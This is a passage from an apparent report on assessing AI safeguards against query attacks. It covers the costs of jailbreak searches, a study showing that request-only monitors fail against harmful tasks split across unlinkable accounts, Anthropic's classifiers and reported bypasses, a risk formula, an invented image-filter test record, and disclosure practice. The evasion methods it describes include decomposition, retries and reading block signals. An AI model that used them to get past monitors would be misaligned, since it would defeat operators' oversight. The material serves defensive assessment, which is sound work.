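The exemption from bans greatly lowers the cost. Suppose the classifier flags only one query in ten, an account is banned after ten flags, and a new account costs $5. A search with 660,000 queries would then require 6,600 accounts and cost $33,000, about 100 times what AISI paid for the queries against Anthropic's safeguard.

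An operator can also compare prompts across accounts, much as stateful detection does for images. A jailbreak search produces plenty of evidence for this kind of monitoring, because it takes very many attempts and the classifier flags some of them as harmful. Detection is much harder when every request looks innocent.

### When the service can't link accounts

Some harmful tasks have parts that are acceptable on their own and that honest users also request. An attacker can collect these parts separately and combine them elsewhere. A monitor can stop this if it can link the requests. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when the requests come from accounts that the service can't connect.

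An attacker could split a task into three parts and request each from a different account. Three strangers who will never share their answers could send the same requests. If the prompts, times and account records are the same in both cases, a monitor that relies only on them has to make the same decision in both. Allowing the requests gives the attacker answers to the whole task, and blocking any of them refuses an honest user. Neither a better prompt classifier nor a filter on the answers solves this, because the prompts and the model's answers would be the same in both cases.

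The monitor can still block some requests at random, but honest users pay for it. Suppose that honest users send 19 requests for a certain part for every one the attacker sends. To stop the attack half the time, the monitor has to block that part half the time, which refuses 9.5 honest requests on average. It does the least damage by blocking whichever part honest users want least. For attackers who make one attempt, Sun and colleagues proved that the lowest success rate the monitor can guarantee across all tasks is

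$$\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{B}{D}\right)$$

where B is the average number of honest requests that the monitor may refuse. D is the number of honest requests for the least-wanted part of each task, added up over all tasks. In their data, D was 1,998 out of 11,393 honest requests. A 1% cap on refusals allows about 114, so an attacker who chose the least protected task would succeed about 94% of the time.

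The monitor does much better if honest users return from familiar accounts while attackers use new ones, because it can then block requests from unfamiliar accounts. In the most favourable setup, this stopped every attack and refused only 0.8% of honest requests, compared with 17.5% when honest users also came from new accounts.

Retries remove this advantage. If each attempt has a 20% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success is 67% after five attempts and 99% after 20. Even in the favourable arrangement, with refusals capped at 1%, attack success reached 37% after two attempts and 92% after 16. The attacker also learns more than the operator from each decision, because the attacker can see which requests get through, while the operator can't tell whether a block stopped an attacker or refused an honest user.

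### The test on 91 tasks

Sun and colleagues tested the argument on 91 synthetic programming tasks related to cyberattacks, run only in a sandbox. Commercial models refused every task when asked directly, and the attacker's own model couldn't complete any of them alone. The tasks had 365 parts in total, and the 11,393 honest requests asked for those same parts. A monitor could refuse at most 1% of these requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic.

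The team compared ten policies. One did nothing, eight were monitors that a service could build, and the last had a perfect list of which request supplied which part. Every policy either failed to stop the attacks or exceeded a cap. Of the eight monitors, the best one that stayed within both caps let 97.6% of attacks succeed at the first attempt. The policy with the perfect list could stop every attack only by refusing 22% of the honest requests. On new families of tasks, the policies within the caps let at least 99% of attacks succeed at the first attempt and all of them by the second.

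For comparison, the team also calculated the result for a monitor given the identity of whoever would combine the answers. It stopped every attack without refusing anyone, so the missing information is who will combine the answers.

These results depend on how many honest users want the same things as the attacker. When there were only as many honest requests as attack requests, one monitor held attack success to 40% on the first attempt, but this rose to 84% after five. Public data don't show how common this overlap is on real services. The tasks are synthetic, and the proof covers only tasks whose parts all look acceptable. If one step is clearly harmful in itself, as many steps in making a weapon would be, an ordinary classifier can block it regardless of who asks.

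Within those conditions, a monitor that sees only requests can't keep both successful attacks and false blocks low. Sun and colleagues suggest three kinds of remedy, each of which changes one of the conditions:

- Reliable identity lets the service recognise that several accounts belong to one person. This could come from identity checks, payment records, reputation or credentials that protect privacy.
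- A cost for new accounts limits retries. If 1% of attempts get through and every block costs the attacker a $5 account, each part costs about $500. That might put off a spammer, but hardly someone who wants to attack a power grid.
- Control over how people use the outputs can prevent them from combining the parts. A service might run code only in its own sandbox, restrict the tools an account can use, or release some results only to authorised users.

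All three make the service less open. They can also fail, for example when an attacker steals or rents a verified account.

### Enforcement and verified access in 2026

Anthropic has adopted some of these measures for its strongest models. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it wrote that preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible. It aims to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale. If a classifier flags a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, a weaker model answers instead. Honest users still get something useful, but Anthropic tells users about the switch, so an attacker still gets the one-bit signal of whether the classifier flagged the request.

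At launch, the classifiers intervened in under 5% of sessions. The January paper reported a much lower rate, 0.05%, but it counted single queries and covered a much narrower range of topics. Over 1,000 hours of bounty testing produced no universal jailbreak, although AISI made progress towards one in a brief test.

Anthropic began to keep all traffic on these models for 30 days to catch attacks that run across many requests. It had previously mentioned, as an example, investigating users who repeatedly set off its classifiers. AISI expects that repeated flags on an ordinary OpenAI account would lead to a ban. Neither of Anthropic's two June announcements gives the number of flags that would get an account banned, so an assessor would have to ask for it or measure it.

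The retention rule does not cover every customer. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a planned system that will monitor prompts stored on a business customer's own servers. Until that system is ready, eligible customers can use the model with no data retention, which leaves fewer records for detecting an attack afterwards.

Three days after the release of Fable 5, the US government restricted foreign nationals' access to the model. Amazon researchers had bypassed its safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic suspended the model for everyone because, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". The government lifted the restriction on 30 June.

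Anthropic found in its own tests that weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, so it considered the bypass minor. It has proposed rating a jailbreak by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of task it unlocks, how little effort an attack then takes, and how easily others could find it. Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but flagged more harmless coding requests.

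Since then, Anthropic has loosened the safeguards in several steps. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that Anthropic cut biology blocks by about 85% in August. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, which is possible if the classifiers have become more accurate. But a classifier that blocks less can also miss more attacks, so an assessor should ask for attack results on both versions.

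Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards and is open to everyone. Organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research that need the abilities those safeguards block can apply for Mythos through verification programs.

Verified access should ease the trade-off that Sun and colleagues describe, because once honest specialists have their own route, blocking sensitive requests on the public model turns away fewer of them. But an employee of a verified organisation could still misuse the access, or someone could steal an account. Because an attacker with a verified account would face fewer safeguards, the operator still has to monitor these accounts.

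## Deciding whether the risk is acceptable and when to retest

Anthropic doubts that anyone can prevent all universal jailbreaks, so it tries to make them slow and difficult. Most operators are in a similar position, since an attacker with enough queries can probably fool almost any deployed model. They have to decide how much of the remaining risk to accept, and they should set that limit before testing, because afterwards they may be tempted to pick one the system already meets.

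### An acceptance criterion

A usable criterion combines the cost of a successful attack with the harm it does, how often the attacker can repeat it, and how soon the operator would notice. Suppose an attacker has a budget B for one campaign and pays c, on average, to find an input that works. Each such input works k times before the operator blocks it, and the attacker manages r successful uses a day. The operator notices the campaign and stops it after T days. The number of successes is then at most

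$$N = \min\left(rT,\;\frac{kB}{c}\right)$$

because the attacker runs out of either time or money. If each success does harm h and the operator expects λ campaigns a year, the operator can accept the risk when

$$\lambda\,h\,N \le L$$

where L is the largest yearly loss it has agreed to bear.

Which defences are worth buying depends on which of the two terms in N is smaller. Detecting attackers a day sooner may prevent nothing if they run out of money first, and doubling the cost of fooling the model may not help if they run out of time first. For a universal jailbreak, k can be in the thousands, which can outweigh a very high c.

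The average yearly harm can be low even when a rare attack would be disastrous. Where one campaign could kill people, the operator also needs a limit on hN, the harm from a single campaign, however unlikely that campaign seems. If even one success would be intolerable, query tests can't establish that the risk is acceptable, because B is a guess about the attacker's budget. The operator then has to rely on controls outside the model or withhold the capability. The harm h should also include losses to people outside the company, or the company will accept too much risk on their behalf.

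The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, has drafted a simpler scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, it gives 0 to 3 points on each of four criteria, and the total determines a rating from low to critical. The criteria closely match those Anthropic proposed for rating jailbreaks. The scale doesn't count how soon the operator would notice the jailbreak, so an operator would have to add that. The same jailbreak's rating can also fall over time as attackers get better tools, because one criterion is how much it adds to the tools they already have. The Forum advises against relying on the draft yet and is taking comments until 21 December 2026.

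### Why "no attack succeeded" is weak evidence

The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes a test in which four AISI experts asked a chatbot for dangerous biological information. The chatbot refused several versions of the request. The experts then used a program to send it thousands of prompts, and it eventually answered. If they had stopped after the first refusals, they could truthfully have reported that no attack succeeded.

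A large query budget doesn't make up for a weak attack. Blacklight withstood very long searches in its developers' tests, but a year later, attacks adapted to the defense beat it with far fewer queries.

The number of inputs matters as well. After n failures the true success rate could still be about 3/n, so if each attempt costs the attacker a, the cost per success could be as low as

$$c_{\min} = \frac{a}{3/n} = \frac{an}{3}$$

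If each attempt costs $15, an attack that fails on all 300 pictures shows that a success costs at least $1,500. Failing on all 30 pictures in a smaller test shows only that a success costs at least $150, which a spammer may easily be able to afford. Both figures apply only to the attacks and query budget tested.

A claim that no attacks succeeded is useful only if it specifies the attacks and their settings, the queries allowed per input, the number of inputs, the permitted changes, what the testers knew, and how many hours of skilled work they put in. An assessor can put a claim like this into the criterion: "None of five attacks tuned to the preprocessing fooled the filter on any of 300 pictures within 5,000 queries each."

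### A worked record for an image filter

This example is invented, including the test results. A second-hand marketplace blocks pictures that show the logo of an illegal betting company. Spammers want to post adverts with the logo, and they succeed if the filter returns any answer other than "blocked". They can open free accounts and see within a minute whether a picture stays up, but they get no scores and can't buy the filter elsewhere. They may add noise, borders or overlays as long as people can still recognise the logo. The marketplace suspends an account at its seventh flag.

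| Assumption | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Price of an account | $5 | Resellers' prices |
| Attacker's budget per campaign (B) | $5,000 | A guess from past spam |
| Successful posts per day (r) | 100 | Posting limits |
| Uses of each working picture (k) | 20 | Removal records |
| Days until the marketplace notices (T) | 10 | Past incidents |
| Campaigns per year (λ) | 12 | Last year's count |
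| Harm per post (h) | $25 | Moderators' time, plus an allowance for users' losses |
| Largest acceptable yearly loss (L) | $30,000 | Management's decision before the test |

The assessor first checks whether spammers need an attack. The filter misses 5 of 10,000 unaltered adverts. Each flag uses up a seventh of an account, or about $0.71, so a spammer who kept uploading unaltered adverts would pay about $1,430 for each one that got through.

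The testers then take 300 adverts that the filter blocks. They try borders and overlays on each one, then a stealthy label-only search, and count the queries from both together. With 50 queries per picture, they use three accounts per attempt and succeed on 12% of pictures, so at $15 per attempt, a working picture costs $15/0.12, or $125. The table also gives the results of a later test, run after the marketplace had added defences and the testers had adapted to them.

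| Queries allowed per picture | Success before defences | Cost per working picture | Success after defences | Cost per working picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 12% | $125 | 5% | $400 |
| 500 | 48% | $250 | 22% | $750 |
| 5,000 | 81% | $704 | 46% | $2,500 |

The smallest budget has the lowest success rate but requires the fewest queries per success, because the attacker can abandon a difficult picture after 50 queries and try another. Budgets below 50 did not reduce the number of queries per success any further. An assessor who based the estimate on the 81% figure would have concluded that the attack needs more than five times as many queries as it does.

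At $125 per working picture, the attacker could afford 800 posts and would have time for 1,000 in ten days. N is the smaller number, 800, so the expected loss is 12 × $25 × 800, or $240,000 a year, which is eight times the limit. To meet the limit, the marketplace has to bring N down to 100.

It chooses four defences. It trains the model on altered adverts, including ones with borders and overlays, and adds a monitor that compares uploads across accounts. It also adds a tool that removes copies of any picture a moderator has taken down, and starts sending users' complaints straight to the moderators.

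When the testers repeat the old attack, it succeeds on only 1% of pictures within 50 queries, and a working picture costs $2,000. They then adapt the attack, using full knowledge of the defences except the monitor's secret salt, and space out their queries to avoid a match. The lowest cost drops to $400. They also vary the copies of each working picture and post an average of four before the tool starts catching them. In a drill, the moderators notice the campaign after two days.

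The attacker can now pay for only 50 posts (4 × 5,000/400), although two days would be enough time for 200. The expected loss is $15,000 a year, half the limit. The 5% success rate comes from only 15 pictures, so the true rate could be about 8%, which would raise the loss to $24,000. The retrained model also misses more unaltered adverts, 10 in 10,000, but getting one through would cost an attacker about $710, which is still more than the attack costs.

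The remaining risk depends heavily on the price of accounts. If accounts fell to $1 each, a working picture would cost $80, and the attacker would run out of time before running out of money. N would then be 200 and the yearly loss $60,000. At the current settings, the marketplace stays within its limit only while a working picture costs at least $200.

The operations director accepts the risk for six months, on condition that an attack still costs more than $200. The director controls the moderation budget and can stop new accounts from posting pictures, and so can act if the estimate proves wrong. The engineers who built the filter provide the evidence but don't sign the acceptance. In signing, the director also accepts that the defences wrongly block about 40 honest listings a day.

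### What laws and standards ask for

The marketplace could not have taken its $30,000 figure from an official text. NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), helps with the threat model but sets no level of robustness for a system to reach. In slides about the taxonomy, Vassilev lists query access among an attacker's capabilities, alongside control over the training data, the model or its source code. According to an OECD summary, the taxonomy also pairs each class of attack with defences and assesses their limits.

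MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems that MITRE still updates, covers access through a public API and indirect access through a product that uses a model. In its entry on limiting queries, which Prompt Risk DB reproduces, MITRE says only that a limit "limits or slows" attacks that optimise an input through queries, and gives no number. MITRE also warns that attackers can do some of their preparation offline, where it is hard to stop. An assessor can use the catalogue to check whether an assessment has missed any attacks, but has to work out the query limit from the product's own test results.

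The EU AI Act has legal force and names adversarial examples. Under the European Commission's *Article 15*, high-risk systems must have an "appropriate level" of robustness and cybersecurity. They must resist outsiders who try to alter their outputs, with measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples. The Act leaves how to measure robustness to benchmarks that the Commission is supposed to encourage. Providers must declare a system's accuracy in its instructions, but Article 15 doesn't require them to declare how it performs under attack.

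These duties don't apply yet. Under a 2026 European Union amendment, they start on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses in Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Systems on the market before those dates are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, except that systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Article 15 doesn't apply directly to cars, aircraft or, since the amendment, machinery, which have their own safety laws. It probably doesn't cover the marketplace's logo filter either.

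In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte and colleagues (2025) found shortcomings in the Act's provisions on both subjects. They tried to connect the provisions' legal terms with machine learning research so that future standards could make those terms measurable.

The closest thing to a checklist is ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard that national standards bodies had to adopt by 30 September 2026. It separates requirements from recommendations:

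- Developers and operators must design AI systems to withstand adversarial attacks.
- A developer that offers an API must apply controls against attacks through it, such as a limit on the rate of queries.
- Developers and operators must publish a policy for reporting vulnerabilities.
- If a developer can't resolve a threat, it must tell the operator, who must tell the users.
- Developers and operators should use independent testers with relevant skills.
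- Developers should test a major update as if it were a new model.

The standard doesn't define how strong an attack the system has to withstand. Operators choose their controls based on cost and other considerations, in line with their "corporate risk tolerance", and ETSI acknowledges that some risk will remain. The standard's examples could also lead an assessor to overlook decision-only attacks. Its examples for threat modelling are poisoned training data and two privacy attacks, and its example for query limits concerns reverse engineering and poisoning.

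Leaving the acceptable level of risk open makes sense because a limit of 1,000 queries might protect a face login but do nothing for an upload filter, and a number fixed in law would soon lag behind new attacks. However, it also lets a company choose a high tolerance for risk when other people bear most of the harm. Regulators could reduce that problem without setting a number by requiring operators to disclose their success curves, query budgets and limit L.

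### Outside testers and disclosure

An operator's own testers tend to share its assumptions, so reports from outsiders are a useful check. The AI Security Institute's *From bugs to bypasses*, a September 2025 post written with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, considers how well the methods for reporting software flaws work for reporting ways to bypass AI safeguards. It covers both programmes that pay for reports and programmes that only receive them.

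According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, the post advises developers to define what counts as success, fix the weaknesses they can find themselves before inviting outsiders, and make reports easy to track and reproduce. It also warns that sorting reports can take a lot of work and that having a programme doesn't in itself make a model safer. Rowe's *Disclosure advice for AI system developers* stresses another of the post's conditions, mature security management, without which a developer may mishandle the reports it receives. The post leaves open how to judge a bypass when nobody knows where the model will be used. An operator who has completed a record like the marketplace's can judge one in its own product, because it knows how much harm each success causes and how long it takes to notice.

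OpenAI launched a public bounty for safety problems in March 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns* reports that it covers ways around bans and controls on automated use. Reports of such bypasses are directly relevant to the difficulty of a query attack, because an easy way to evade suspension can make a search that needs many queries practical. Jailbreaks in general are outside the public programme, but OpenAI runs private campaigns for some of the most serious kinds.

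To qualify for a reward from OpenAI, a reported agent hijacking must be reproducible at least half the time, according to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI's models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026). The rule keeps staff from investigating flukes, but an attack that works one time in ten has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 22 tries. If attackers can easily retry, an operator should also accept reports of less reliable attacks.

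Researchers also need to know that a company won't sue them. HackerOne introduced a standard promise for AI testing in January 2026. According to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing* (2026), companies that adopt it agree not to take legal action over good-faith research, to waive some restrictive terms of service, and to support researchers if third parties bring claims. The promise covers only systems that the company owns or controls, so if a marketplace sends its pictures to another firm's model, researchers may still need that firm's permission.

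AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* argues that developers often provide no way to report jailbreaks, that most existing channels demand overly broad secrecy agreements, and that developers assess the reports themselves, using rules that outsiders can't see. It proposes an independent clearinghouse to assess reports and pass them to every affected company. The NCSC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Toolkit* recommends at least a dedicated email address or web form, so that a report reaches someone who can help fix the problem.

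A common report format would also help. DCOD's *Signalement des failles d'IA* (2026) describes FLARE-AI, a free tool by 49 experts that turns a few answers into a machine-readable report. It requires at least six pieces of information and accepts up to thirty, including the exact version of the model and how the finder accessed it. Operators need both details to tell whether a report concerns the system they tested. The tool keeps no central copy, and the finder decides who receives the report.

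Nobody seems to have published a current count of the organisations that test their AI systems against adversarial examples. The nearest figure is from 2021 and concerns ordinary software. Bugcrowd, which sells bounty programmes, found that 9% of the 500 largest US companies had a policy for reporting vulnerabilities, according to Think Digital Partners' *Governments taking the lead in adoption of VDPs as a security standard* (2023). More companies may have one now, but a policy for receiving reports doesn't show that anyone has tested the model. An assessor should therefore ask a supplier for its test results and not assume that testing is normal practice.

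### When to retest

A decision to accept the risk applies to one system under one set of assumptions. The following events can invalidate it, and responding to some of them takes much less work than a full test.

| Event | What may be out of date | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| A new or retrained model, or a new blocking threshold | The whole success curve | Repeat the full test, including adapted attacks |
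| Changed resizing, cropping, compression or file formats | The settings of every attack in the test | Retune the attacks and repeat the test |
| A cheaper published attack | The cost per success | Run the new attack on the existing inputs |
| A new way to observe decisions, such as an API, a detailed refusal message or a downloadable app | The threat model and the price of a query | Rewrite the threat model, then redo the cost estimate and the affected tests |
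| An incident | The estimates of harm, frequency, reuse and time to notice | Reproduce the attack and replace estimates with measurements |
| Cheaper accounts or weaker enforcement | The cost per success | Recalculate from the existing results |

A newly published attack can change the test result, but it is easy to miss because nothing in the operator's own system has changed. DPAttack, for example, more than doubled ADBA's success rate on Tencent's image service. Someone therefore has to follow the research, and the acceptance needs an expiry date in case they miss something. The marketplace can handle most new papers quickly by testing the attack on the existing 300 adverts. If the attack still costs more than $200 per working picture and no other assumption has changed, the decision stands.

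Operators who rent a model may not know when it has changed. ETSI recommends that developers offer previews and versioned APIs, which would let an operator test a new version before switching to it. Without these, the operator can keep a few dozen pairs of nearly identical images that fall on opposite sides of the decision boundary and send them to the service every day. If the service doesn't add random noise and several of the labels suddenly change, the supplier has probably altered the model or its preprocessing.
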